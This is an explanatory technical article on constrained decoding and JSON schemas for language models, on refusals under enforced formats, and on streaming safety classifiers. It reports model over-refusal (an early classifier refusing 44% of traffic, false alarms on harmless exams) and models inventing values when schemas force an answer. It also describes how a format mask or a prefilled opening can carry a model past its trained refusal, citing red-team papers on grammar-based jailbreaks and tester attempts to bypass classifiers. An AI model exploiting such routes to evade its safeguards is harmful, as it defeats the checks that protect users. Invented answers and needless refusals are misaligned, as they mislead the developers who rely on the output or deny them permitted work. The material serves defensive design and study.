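| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 12 | 13 | 21 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 42 | 42 | 42 | 45 |
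| QwQ-32B | 37 | 38 | 43 | 46 |

Across all nine models, adding a mask changed accuracy by −1 to +5 points when the prompt did not ask for reasoning. When the models did reason, CRANE raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points. The mask also limited formulas to variables defined in the problem, so some of the gain may come from that rule. Reasoning also made responses longer, with the average from Qwen2.5-Math-7B growing from 27 to 159 tokens.

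*Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar method, in which the model reasons freely until it produces certain trigger tokens, and the software then enforces the format.

On a service that applies one schema to the whole reply, a developer can put a text field for reasoning before the answer field. The reasoning must come first because the model cannot use reasoning it has not yet written. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Structured outputs create false confidence* warns that some engines reorder fields. Anthropic's service, for instance, writes mandatory fields before optional ones, so an optional reasoning field would come after a mandatory answer. A length limit can also leave too little room for reasoning. Kurt's schema allowed 250 characters, which is enough to list the last letters of four names but too little for many harder problems.

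### Writing freely and parsing afterwards

BoundaryML, a developer tools company, argues for leaving the model's answer unconstrained and extracting the data afterwards. Lijin's *Structured Outputs Create False Confidence* gives the example of a receipt for 0.46 units of bananas. With OpenAI's structured output, GPT-5.2 returned a quantity of 1 and a price of 0.32. Without it, the model returned a quantity of 0.46 and a unit price of 0.69, which multiply to about 0.32.

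The mask did not prevent the correct answer, because the schema allowed decimal quantities. The example also uses only one receipt. Only the free-text prompt asked the model to explain its reasoning, so the comparison changes how much the model was prompted to reason as well as the decoding method.

Lijin's stronger objection concerns the reasoning field. Inside a JSON string, the model has to write each line break as `\n` and put a backslash before each quotation mark. Lijin cites tests by the makers of the coding tool Aider in which such escaping made models perform substantially worse. Reasoning models can avoid the problem by reasoning before they begin the formatted answer. Lijin accepted this in December 2025 but said it worked only with expensive frontier models, not with many commonly used ones.

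Lijin instead recommends describing the format in the prompt, letting the model answer freely, and running a tolerant parser on the response. The parser finds the JSON within the surrounding text, repairs missing commas or quotation marks, and converts values to the right types. This approach lets the model reason or explain a problem, but it cannot guarantee a usable record. A repair can also hide a mistake, for example by turning a single name into a list when the model has left out the other names.

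In BoundaryML's own test on a function-calling benchmark, GPT-4o was 93.63% accurate with this method and 91.37% accurate with constrained decoding. Lijin says the company should repeat the test, which dates from 2024. After readers objected to the article, Lijin accepted Kurt's criticism of Tam and colleagues and narrowed the main claim. The revised claim is that constrained decoding makes it easy to replace visible parsing errors with wrong values that developers may not notice.

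Both companies have a commercial interest in this dispute. .txt promotes dotjson, its engine for enforcing JSON schemas, and BoundaryML develops BAML, an open-source language that includes the kind of parser Lijin recommends. Independent tests such as Castillo's therefore deserve more weight than either company's figures.

### Schemas that leave room for the right answer

A mask can also force an error when the schema excludes the correct value. In another of Lijin's examples, the model would write a quantity of 51.7, but the schema requires a whole number. Once the model has written `51`, the mask blocks the decimal point, so the record contains 51 even though 52 is closer. Changing the schema to allow decimals fixes this without removing the mask.

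The same applies to missing information, which the schema has to let the model record as `null`. Suppose the model gives `null` a probability of 0.95 and the opening quotation mark of a text value 0.04. If the schema allows only text, the quotation mark's probability rises to 1. If the schema also allows `null`, then `null` has a probability of

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.04) ≈ 0.96

Developers should also check how often the model returns `null` when the information is present. Similarly, Lijin warns that error messages become more likely the more the prompt mentions errors.

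Field names can also guide the model. The Hacker News commenter recommends `durationInMilliseconds` over `duration` because the longer name specifies the unit. A mask would allow a number in seconds under either name.

### Correctness in web API calls

In most of these tests, the mask controlled the form of the answer but added little information about the task. But in their experiments on web API calls, Maninger and colleagues used masks that contain the addresses and parameters each service accepts. They counted a call as correct only if it ran and produced exactly the expected request.

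On their 395 synthetic tasks, when the model wrote the whole call, the average share of correct calls rose from 13% without a mask to 28% with one. When the prompt already supplied the address and method, it rose from 26% to 57%. The averages leave out models that produced no runnable code. This removed almost all the Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3.1 models from the whole-call average without a mask, so the 13% and 28% cover different groups of models. Still, every model they could test with constraints improved on these tasks. With the address supplied, the 70-billion-parameter Code Llama reached 72% with a mask, compared with 59% for GPT-4o without one.

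However, among models that could produce working code without constraints, adding them lowered the share of calls that ran from 92% to 81% for whole calls and from 98% to 85% when the address was supplied. Maninger and colleagues suggest that distorted probabilities may be responsible. Their constraints also allowed only one way of writing each call, which some models may not normally use.

Results were less consistent on 28 tasks taken from real code on GitHub. Correctness fell for 6 of 23 models when they wrote whole calls and for 3 of 23 when the address was supplied. Each task accounts for 3.6 percentage points, so most of the drops may mean little. However, the smallest Qwen model lost 82% of its correct answers. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer of the mistakes the mask prevents.

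Maninger and colleagues also tried putting relevant API documentation in the prompt. On the synthetic tasks, this alone raised the average for whole calls to 22%, mainly by helping models find the right address. Combining it with the mask produced the best whole-call result, 67% for the largest DeepSeek-Coder model. But when the prompt already supplied the address, using documentation with the mask reduced the average number of correct calls by 14% compared with the mask alone. The models tended to include optional parameters from the documentation, which the mask allowed because they were valid.

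## Leaving room for refusal when the format is fixed, from 2024

A schema that allows only whole numbers can force a wrong quantity, and a schema that allows only finished answers can block a refusal in the same way. Suppose a forum uses a model to sort new posts and accepts only this object:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "category": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["allowed", "spam", "abuse"]
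    }
  },
  "required": ["category"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Apart from spacing, the grammar for this schema accepts exactly three outputs, none of which is a refusal. If a post is so violent that the model would normally decline to process it, the mask blocks the first word of the refusal and the model has to pick a category. The forum then receives a valid record with no sign that anything unusual happened. A free-text field lets the model write a refusal, but the program may then save the refusal as ordinary data, such as a customer's name.

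### Why the first few tokens mattered

Blocking the start of a refusal was an especially serious problem for models from a few years ago. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training had mainly changed the first few tokens of an answer.

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Starting the answers of the base model, which had no safety training, with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%. A model could therefore appear safe even if training taught it little more than how to begin its answers.

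The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest of the answer, given the first token)

If training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's first token from 0.7 to 0.001 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 0.9, the probability of the whole answer falls from 0.63 to 0.0009. The training then appears to have worked in an ordinary test, but once an answer gets past its first token, the rest still has a probability of 0.9. A mask that requires an opening brace, which is harmless in itself, can therefore carry the model past the point where it would have refused.

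Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training data. People do not normally write sample answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal gets little practice at recovering from a harmful opening.

To fix this, they supplied that practice through "safety recovery examples", each made up of a harmful request, the first part of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. They retrained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 of these, with harmful openings of up to 100 tokens, and mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful. When an answer already contained five harmful tokens, the original model continued with harmful content 42.1% of the time and the retrained one 2.8%. With 40 tokens, the figures were 57.0% and 4.5%. The model's score on ordinary instructions fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

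### Refusals that begin later

Other researchers developed the same idea. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) notes that a model that can refuse only at the start has to decide from the request alone, before its answer reveals where the request leads. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) combines training on recovery with a penalty that makes harmful content less likely. The staged training in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method at positions 20 to 100, averaged across three models.

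Recovery training has limits when much of a harmful answer is already written. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Gemma 2 9B trained with Qi and colleagues' method. With 500 tokens of a harmful answer already in place, it refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests, while the ordinary version almost never refused.

Zhang and colleagues leave the model's weights unchanged and check the answer at intervals, for example every 100 tokens. The software copies the text so far into a side branch, adds the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn, and lets the model write up to 20 more. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the main answer. A second version reads the model's internal state at the added tokens without generating text. It stopped nearly all the harmful answers, even after 2,500 tokens.

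None of this training adds a refusal option to the grammar, so a model that has learned to refuse at any point can still only output one of the forum's three categories. The training helps more in a long text field, where the model can stop supplying harmful detail and write something else. A server that used the side-branch check with a schema would have to turn off the mask in the branch for the model to write a refusal there.

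### Three places to put a refusal

A system can let the model refuse outside the schema, include a value for refusal in the schema, or have a separate classifier decide whether to refuse.

| Design | Who implements it | What the program receives | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal outside the schema | Whoever runs the decoding software | A marked refusal in place of the record | The program ignores the mark, or the model never refuses |
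| Error or null value inside the schema | The developer who writes the schema | A valid record containing that value | The model invents an answer, or uses the value too often |
| Separate classifier | The provider or operator, or a developer who adds one | An error, an empty response or a partial one | It blocks harmless text, misses harmful text or breaks the JSON |

In the first design, the decoder could let the model choose between a JSON object and a special refusal token followed by free text. If the model gives the refusal token a probability of 0.90 and the opening brace 0.06, a mask that allows only those two tokens rescales the probabilities to about 0.94 and 0.06, so the model will usually refuse. But if the model can choose only at the first token, it cannot switch to the refusal token after starting the object.

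The second design works on any engine that can enforce the schema. The forum could add `cannot_classify` to its list of categories. For a larger record, the developer can define a field named `result` that holds either the complete answer or an error object with a reason. The output always parses, but the program has to check whether it received an answer or an error.

A classifier does not depend on the model's willingness to refuse. It is useful because its mistakes are separate from the model's, but it also adds false alarms. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 13.2% of the items in MMLU, a set of exam questions, and 6.7% of the items in a programming test. On XSTest, which contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, it flagged only 1.3%, while Gemma 2 refused 14.0%.

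The designs can also be combined. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes a system in which a classifier labels the request and, if the label is "harmful", constrained decoding forces the model to write a standard refusal. The paper proves that the outcome is the same as if the classifier had blocked the request, so any error in the label carries over to the response.

### OpenAI's refusal field and Anthropic's precedence rule

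Since August 2024, OpenAI's `refusal` field has let a model refuse without following the schema. In the launch announcement's sample response, this field holds the model's explanation and the usual `content` field is missing. In a streamed response, refusal text arrives through separate events, so a program can keep it separate from the JSON. OpenAI does not explain in the announcement how the decoder lets the refusal past the mask.

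In the sample, the refusal's `finish_reason` is `stop`, the same value as for a successful answer, because the model finished writing. A program that checks only this field will wrongly treat the refusal as a completed record.

On Anthropic's service, a refusal takes precedence over the schema. After a refusal, the program receives HTTP status 200, the stop reason `refusal` and text that might not match the schema. The customer pays for any tokens generated, but if the refusal comes before any output, the `content` list is empty and there is no charge.

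Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about whether this stop reason comes from the model or a classifier, so it is unclear what happens when the model would decline under an enforced schema but no classifier intervenes. Developers who depend on that case would need to test it.

### One refused post, two programs

Suppose the forum uses OpenAI's service and the model refuses to process a violent post. The first program checks for a refusal and for an unfinished answer before it reads the category:

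```python
choice = completion.choices[0]

if choice.message.refusal or choice.finish_reason != "stop":
    send_to_moderator(post)
else:
    record = json.loads(choice.message.content)
    file_post(post, record["category"])
```

The `refusal` field contains text, so the program sends the post to a human moderator. The second program assumes that the service always returns valid JSON, and its developer has added a default in case something goes wrong:

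```python
try:
    record = json.loads(choice.message.content)
    category = record["category"]
except Exception:
    category = "allowed"

file_post(post, category)
```

There is no content to parse, so `json.loads` raises an error. The program catches it, sets the category to `allowed` and publishes the post. As a result, the posts most likely to trigger a refusal are also the most likely to be published. Without the default, the program would crash, which would be easier to notice.

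On Anthropic's service, the first program would check `stop_reason` before reading any text. The basic example in Anthropic's guide takes the first piece of text and passes it straight to a JSON parser. After a refusal, the example would fail because the text would be either missing or not complete JSON.

Automatically retrying a refused request on the same model usually leads to another refusal. Anthropic recommends trying a different model instead. It also recommends counting refusals separately, because they do not show up in error rates.

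### Required fields with no true answer

The same conflict arises when a harmless input lacks a value that the schema requires.

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested this with social media posts that showed 12,400 likes and 870 replies but not the text of the replies. Thirteen models had to describe how people had reacted. They answered in prose, in JSON that allowed `insufficient_evidence` or `null`, and in JSON whose required fields had no such option. Usman requested the JSON in the prompt and did not enforce it with a mask. The table gives the percentage of answers with invented content for six of the models.

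| Model | Prose | JSON with the option | JSON without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5's results are the clearest evidence that a format can cause a model to invent content. When answering in prose, it almost always acknowledged that it had no replies to judge, and when the schema included a way to indicate this, it always used that option. Usman concludes more broadly that the form itself causes hallucination, but most of the other models also invented reactions in prose, so the schema accounts for at most a small part of their hallucination.

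Haiku scored zero in the last column because it answered in prose when the prompt required JSON. Opus also broke the format in 39 of 53 attempts. A mask with no refusal path would have prevented these format breaks, so both models might do worse on an engine that enforces the schema.

Whether a model invented an answer also depended on the type of field. In a second test, GPT-5.5 filled in records for customer calls without transcripts. In all 20 cases it invented the customer's mood, which it had to choose from a fixed list, but it never invented the required quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in a text field. When the transcript was present, all four commercial models filled in every field correctly.

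An option to decline helps only if the model uses it. Usman repeated the social media test with enforced decoding on five open-weight models, 40 times each. Every output contained invented content, although `insufficient_evidence` or `null` was available. The models chose the option 12 times in total, always for how controversial the post was and never for the mood, the themes or the sample reaction. Usman interprets this as reluctance to forgo an answer. A simpler explanation is that the models did not recognise that evidence was missing, since the same five invented reactions in 82% to 100% of their prose answers. The test does not show how a model that is careful in prose would use the option with enforced decoding.

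Instructions alone were also unreliable. Telling GPT-5.5 not to infer a mood made no difference when the schema required one, though this part of the study had only ten trials per model. *PhantomFill* is a preprint by a single researcher that uses artificial examples, so its percentages are weak evidence of how often this happens in real applications.

Some prompts tell models to enter filler when they cannot find a value. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, instructs models to write `#` in a required text field and to choose the first entry in a fixed list with no default. A program can recognise `#` as a placeholder, but if a list of sentiments begins with `positive`, a missing value looks the same as a real `positive`.

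### Checking the schema as well as the prompt

Red-team research, including *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (2025) and *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026), has found that format constraints can weaken trained refusals. Model developers, providers and application developers can each do something about this.

A developer can train a model to keep its content safe even when it cannot refuse in words. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* sets defenders the goal of a model that refuses malicious requests when it can write prose and avoids writing malicious code when it can write only code. The paper assumes that defenders cannot rely on input filters, because anyone who downloads a model controls how it runs and filters slow down a hosted service. The first reason is stronger, since large providers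 already accept the delay.

A provider can screen the schema. The customer writes its field names, descriptions and permitted values, and these affect what the model produces, so a classifier that checks only the prompt misses part of the request. The provider can check a schema once when compiling it and store the result with the grammar. It should also check the schema together with each prompt, because two harmless pieces of text can form a harmful request. Finally, it should check the completed record, since a schema that passes can still contain an open text field.

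Some schema content leads to refusals. Anthropic warns that a field asking for the model's thinking or step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal in the `reasoning_extraction` category, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead. This complicates the common advice to put a reasoning field before the answer. Trying another model does not help, so the developer has to change the prompt.

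Application developers can check a schema for forced answers before putting it into use. Usman suggests an automatic check that flags every required field with a fixed list of values and no option for an unknown answer. The check should also flag lists with a minimum length. On Anthropic's service, allowing `null` uses up one of the 16 fields that may have several types, but adding `unknown` to a list of text values should not.

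The check can confirm that the option exists, but whether a model uses it has to be tested. The test should include the same inputs with and without the relevant information, to catch both invented values and needless use of `unknown`. In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson and colleagues score these errors separately. They count a value as a hallucination when the correct entry is `null`, and a missing field as an omission when the document contains a value. A hospital might prefer an omission that a nurse can fill in, while a shop sorting product reviews might accept a few wrong guesses.

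## Safety classifiers that read output as it is written, 2025 to 2026

Even when a schema includes a refusal option, the model might not use it, so providers also check output with separate classifiers. When a service streams its answers, the classifier has to score text while the model is still writing it. This lets the service stop a harmful answer early, but stopping in the middle of a JSON object leaves the developer's program with text it cannot parse.

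### Scoring an unfinished answer

Many safety classifiers are language models that read a finished response and then write a label such as "unsafe". *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) explains why this suits streaming badly: writing a label after every token of the response multiplies the cost by the length of the label. The open-weight classifier it describes has a small scoring layer on top of a language model with 0.8 billion parameters. At position *t* in the response, the layer computes

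*p*ₜ = softmax(*Wh*ₜ + *b*)

for two outcomes, safe and unsafe. Here *h*ₜ is a list of 1,024 numbers that the model computes from the text so far, and *W* and *b* are weights learned in training. The model works from left to right, so *h*ₜ depends only on the prompt and on the response up to that token. One pass through the response therefore gives a score for every point in it.

A streaming classifier saves more computation as the response gets longer. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares two versions of an open-weight classifier from Alibaba, one that writes labels and one made for streaming. To use the label-writing version on a stream, the team resubmitted the whole response after every 32 tokens. At that rate, checking a 1,000-token response means processing about 17,000 tokens instead of 1,000, unless the server can reuse its earlier work.

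*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic system that stops a response as soon as one score passes a threshold. *NExT-Guard* (2026) uses the same rule to compare streaming classifiers, so a single trigger at any point marks the whole response as unsafe. Under this rule, longer answers give a classifier more chances to raise a false alarm. If every token had an independent one-in-100,000 chance of a false alarm, a 1,000-token answer would have about a 1% chance. In practice, scores at neighbouring tokens are closely related, so the risk would increase less with length.

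Designers reduce these false alarms by requiring more than one suspicious token. The Qwen Team's streaming version flags a response only after two suspicious tokens in a row. In a later Anthropic system, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, average the raw scores of 16 consecutive tokens during training. Suppose 15 harmless tokens each have a raw score of −4 and one odd token has a score of 8. The average is

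(15 × (−4) + 8) / 16 = −3.25

which corresponds to a 4% probability of harm. The odd token alone would have produced a probability above 99.9%. On live text, the system uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it needs to store only one number per response. Averaging also means that the system reacts slightly later when an answer really does become harmful.

### Learning where an answer turns harmful

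Most training labels describe whole responses, but a streaming classifier has to score unfinished ones. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless paragraph about laboratory safety, and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. If the training data labels every token of that answer harmful and every token of the other harmless, the classifier learns to give the shared paragraph a 0.5 probability of being harmful.

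Sharma and colleagues address this by gradually changing the training target. At first, the score at each token has to match the label of the whole response. Later, the target applies to the highest score so far. This maximum can never fall, just as the service cannot undo a stop, so the classifier learns to raise its score only when it has strong evidence.

Cunningham and colleagues instead give each token a weight that grows exponentially with its score. A token with a raw score of 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a score of −4. Low scores on the harmless opening of a harmful answer therefore add almost nothing to the training loss, while a high score anywhere in a harmless answer adds a lot.

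The Qwen Team looks for the token at which each harmful response becomes harmful. Several language models complete the response from every possible cut-off point, and the label-writing classifier checks the completed responses. A cut-off point is suspect if at least 85% of its completed responses are unsafe or controversial. Because a model can turn a harmless opening into a harmful answer, another model then checks the opening alone. The harmful label starts at the earliest token that both checks flag.

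The training text is largely synthetic. Sharma and colleagues start with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that describes permitted and restricted content. Language models then write questions and answers for each category. The team varies this text by translating it and having language models rephrase it, and adds harmless text collected from contractors. When the policy changes, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate new training data. The Qwen Team trained its label-writing version on more than 1.19 million human-labelled and synthetic samples. Its classifiers have a "controversial" label for text that reasonable policies treat differently, so an operator can decide whether to block it.

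### What the classifiers block, and at what cost

The first version of Constitutional Classifiers that Anthropic opened to outside testers would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it far too cautious for everyday use. An estimated 183 active testers spent about 4,700 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None found a single method that produced answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

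Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version for chemical weapons. It blocked 95% of automated test attempts, while the same model without classifiers blocked 14%. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, it led to 19 more refusals, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. Using API prices, they estimated that the classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs, assuming that they read each output after it was complete.

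They also tested whether stops came early enough by cutting each blocked answer at the token that would have triggered the stop. In 117 of 10,000 attempts, the text before the cut already contained harmful information.

Most of the computation used for filtering came from running large classifiers on everything. Cunningham and colleagues put a linear probe in front of the classifier, a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model already computes while writing its answer. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The system runs the larger classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt, only when the probe's score is high enough. The final score gives the probe a weight of 55% and the classifier 45%.

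The table compares this design with three others that the researchers tested. It lists the computing power used relative to a rebuilt version of the 2025 system. A serious failure means a tester obtained detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious failures per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 system | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
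| One classifier that reads prompt and response | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The probe greatly reduced computation because it passed only about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. The reduction in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare their system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 system's 0.38%, but their rebuilt version of the 2025 system refused only 0.073%, and two of the intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

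The improvement in defence is also uncertain because serious failures were rare. The final system had one in about 198,000 attempts. At the rebuilt system's failure rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 failures on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The questions and rewards also changed between rounds of testing. Still, testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a single method that worked for all eight questions.

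The 0.05% figure comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, during which the new system scored responses without acting on them. It includes justified refusals, so the rate of false refusals must be lower. Individual applications could see very different rates. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in refusals on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic, so a company that sells laboratory software should measure its own refusal rate.

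The Qwen Team reports that its streaming classifier with 4 billion parameters averaged an F1 score of 81.8 on labelled test sets of English responses, compared with 83.7 for the label-writing version, which can read the whole answer before deciding. In about 86% of 813 harmful or controversial responses, the streaming version first flagged a problem in the same sentence that human annotators had marked. The team found detection harder in text that included a model's reasoning, which tends to be informal and loosely organised. In that text, the classifier detected the problem within the first 128 tokens about 67% of the time.

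An F1 score does not directly show how often a classifier's stops will be wrong in live traffic, because harmful answers are usually much rarer there than in test sets. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its F1 score is 94. If only one answer in 1,000 is harmful, then among 100,000 answers the classifier correctly stops 90 and wrongly stops 999, so more than nine in ten of its stops are mistakes.

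### Holding text back or showing it at once

While a classifier scores new text, a service can either hold that text back or send it immediately, as in AWS's two modes.

Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second. If the service checks text in blocks of 100 tokens before sending it, the reader waits at least two seconds for the first words. If the service sends text immediately and the classifier takes half a second to score each token, the reader receives about 25 more tokens after the one that triggered the stop.

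Microsoft offers both approaches to all customers on its GPT models. By default, its service buffers text, filters it and then releases it in chunks. Its Asynchronous Filter mode removes the buffer and runs the filter alongside the stream. Customers choose the mode for a whole deployment, the copy of a model that their application calls. A company might use one deployment for a chat window and another for text that has to pass the filter before anyone reads it.

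In a 2024 discussion on OpenAI's forum, *GPT4o Hangs after first chunk*, a developer traced a pause in the stream to Microsoft's default filter and reported a dramatic improvement after switching modes. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream* suggests the same change to developers whose text arrives in large, slow chunks. The buffer also keeps blocked text from reaching the user, but both sources treat it only as a speed problem. AWS says its own buffered mode is also more accurate.

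Microsoft also has a mode that labels harmful content but leaves it in the response. According to *Announcing key updates to Responsible AI features and content filters* (2024), this option is open to customers whom Microsoft has approved for modified filters. This mode keeps a JSON object whole and lets the developer's program decide what to do with it, but the program has to check the labels.

The software that stops the output can also fail. During Anthropic's invitation-only test, a deployment mistake let testers receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the text. As a result, one report at first appeared to show a method that worked on every question.

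Neither approach can guarantee a complete JSON object. A buffer can withhold the next chunk, but the server may already have sent the first half of the record. If a program needs the whole record before it can act, streaming has little benefit, and requesting a complete answer is simpler. Streaming is more useful when an application displays each field as it arrives.

### What a JSON object changes for a classifier

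A sentence usually carries some of its own context, while a record may put the context in another field:

```json
{"tone": "threatening", "message": "See you on Friday."}
```

The message is harmless in isolation, so a filter that scores each value separately would probably pass it, whereas one that scores the whole object can take the tone into account. Field order also affects a streaming classifier. If `message` came before `tone`, a service that sends text immediately would deliver the message before the classifier had processed the word that changes its meaning.

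Separating values from field names can also cause false alarms. A forum's moderation record might include an abusive post under the name `quoted_post`, which shows that the text is evidence. A classifier that reads the post without that name cannot tell that it is quoted. Neutral codes such as `M1` and `M2`, which keep a patient's medicines out of a schema, cause a similar problem, because a classifier cannot interpret them unless it also reads the prompt that defines them.

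Tool arguments depend even more on context. The object `{"path": "/home/anna/thesis"}` could be passed to a tool that opens a folder or to one that deletes it, and the tool's name is usually outside the object. Even with the name, the classifier needs the user's request to tell whether the deletion is wanted. Judging that is a different task from the one a classifier learns when it is trained to recognise instructions for making weapons.

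JSON also differs from prose in its repeated field names, isolated numbers and escaped line breaks, and a mask may lead the model to write tokens it would otherwise rarely choose. These differences might change the activations that a probe reads inside the model. Accuracy could fall, but it could also rise, because a fixed format might make some content easier to recognise.

Sharma and colleagues, Cunningham and colleagues and the Qwen Team give no separate accuracy figures for JSON or tool arguments in their main results. Their classifiers may work as well on these formats as on prose, so the missing figures are not evidence of a weakness. Sharma and colleagues tested people's attempts to bypass the classifiers only in a chatbot and name other uses as an open question. The live traffic in the 2026 study may have included JSON, but the published refusal rate combines all formats. A direct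 test would present the same harmless and harmful content as prose and as JSON or tool arguments, then compare how often the classifier stops each version.

### A stop halfway through a record

Suppose a software company uses one of Anthropic's models to turn support tickets into records with three fields: `customer`, `summary` and `severity`. One customer reports that an email attachment installed malware. Summarising the ticket is harmless, but Anthropic warns that benign security work can trigger its classifiers. The company's program streams the model's answer and collects the text as it arrives.

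| Event | Text the program has collected |
|---|---|
| The stream opens | None |
| Text begins to arrive | `{"customer": "Acme Ltd",` |
| More text arrives | `{"customer": "Acme Ltd", "summary": "The attachment installed a` |
| The classifier stops the response | The same |

The service then sends a final update with the reason for the stop:

```json
{
  "stop_reason": "refusal",
  "stop_details": {"type": "refusal", "category": "cyber"}
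}
```

It also includes a short explanation, which Anthropic tells developers to display but not to write code that depends on, because the wording may change. In September 2025, Anthropic supplied only the stop reason, so developers could not tell which policy had caused the stop.

If the program ignores the stop reason and passes the text to Python's JSON parser, the parser raises this error:

```text
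Unterminated string starting at: line 1 column 37 (char 36)
```

Column 37 holds the quotation mark that opens the summary. The text ended too early, but every token up to that point was valid. A developer who finds only this error in a log might wrongly suspect the schema or the decoder.

A tolerant parser, like the one Lijin recommends for free-form answers, could hide the problem by closing the quotation mark and the brace, producing a record whose summary is "The attachment installed a". If `severity` is optional, the repaired record matches the schema, and the company may store it as a finished ticket.

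A correct program checks the stop reason first. If the stop reason is a refusal, the program discards the fragment and sends the original ticket to a different model. It parses the new answer only after checking that the answer is complete. Anthropic says that in a longer conversation, the refusals continue until the developer removes or rewrites the turn that caused them.

A company with thousands of tickets might submit them as a batch instead. In a batch, a refused item has the result type `succeeded` because the request itself worked, and the stop reason `refusal` appears inside the result. A program that counts successes would therefore include refused items. The developer has to find them and send them to another model separately.

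### Which refusals customers pay for

Under the rules Anthropic published in September 2026, it charges for some refusals that arrive before the model has written anything, depending on the category.

| Category | What it covers | Charge before any output |
|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | Cyber harm, such as malware | No |
| `bio` | Biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Yes |
| `frontier_llm` | Help with developing competing AI models | Yes |
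| `reasoning_extraction` | Requests for the model's internal reasoning | Yes |
| `general_harms` | Other parts of the usage policy | No |

Anthropic does not charge for refusals without a category if they come before any output. It says it charges for refusals in the three categories where it measures few false positives, to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It may change which categories it charges for as it keeps measuring false positives.

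If the classifier stops an answer after output has begun, the customer pays for the prompt and all the text already streamed, whatever the category. Suppose the support ticket and its instructions take up 3,000 tokens, the classifier stops the answer after 20 tokens, and another model then writes a complete record of 60 tokens. The customer pays for 6,000 input tokens and 80 output tokens, with each model's tokens charged at that model's price.

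Customers may get part of this cost back as a credit. Services can store the processed beginning of a prompt so that later requests cost less, but a second model cannot use the first model's stored copy. On most of its models with these classifiers, Anthropic refunds the cost of storing the prompt again. According to AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)*, customers have five minutes to use the credit, and the retry must match the original conversation and tools exactly, so a developer who rewords the prompt to avoid another refusal would lose the credit.

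### When another model finishes the answer

Developers can ask Anthropic to retry a refused request automatically on another model. They can accept the model Anthropic recommends for that category of refusal or choose up to three models themselves. The retry happens only after a classifier stop, not when a server is overloaded. If the fallback model is overloaded, the developer gets the refusal.

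If the developer asked for a complete answer, the service discards what the stopped model wrote, and the fallback model starts again. If the answer is streaming, the fallback model continues from the partial text. This is convenient for prose because the reader keeps what is already on the screen. For a JSON object, the result depends on whether the mask also continues from the right place.

Anthropic does not explain in *Refusals and fallback* how a continuation follows a schema. It requires the request to be valid for every fallback model a developer lists, so a model without structured output should not be able to take over a request that uses it. But it does not specify how the second model's decoder handles an incomplete object. AWS also lets a customer add the partial answer to a retry so that another model can continue it, and gives no rule for schemas either.

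One possibility is that the service runs its parser over the text the first model wrote and then builds each mask from that point. The fallback model might then complete the example with

```text
 remote-access tool.", "severity": "high"}
```

and the two pieces together would form one valid object. The software would need to process the old text character by character if the models use different tokens.

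The grammar may instead start from the beginning. The fallback model would then have to open a new object, and the program would receive the fragment followed by a complete record. Joining the two would produce invalid JSON, although the record would be valid by itself. A program written for one case would fail in the other.

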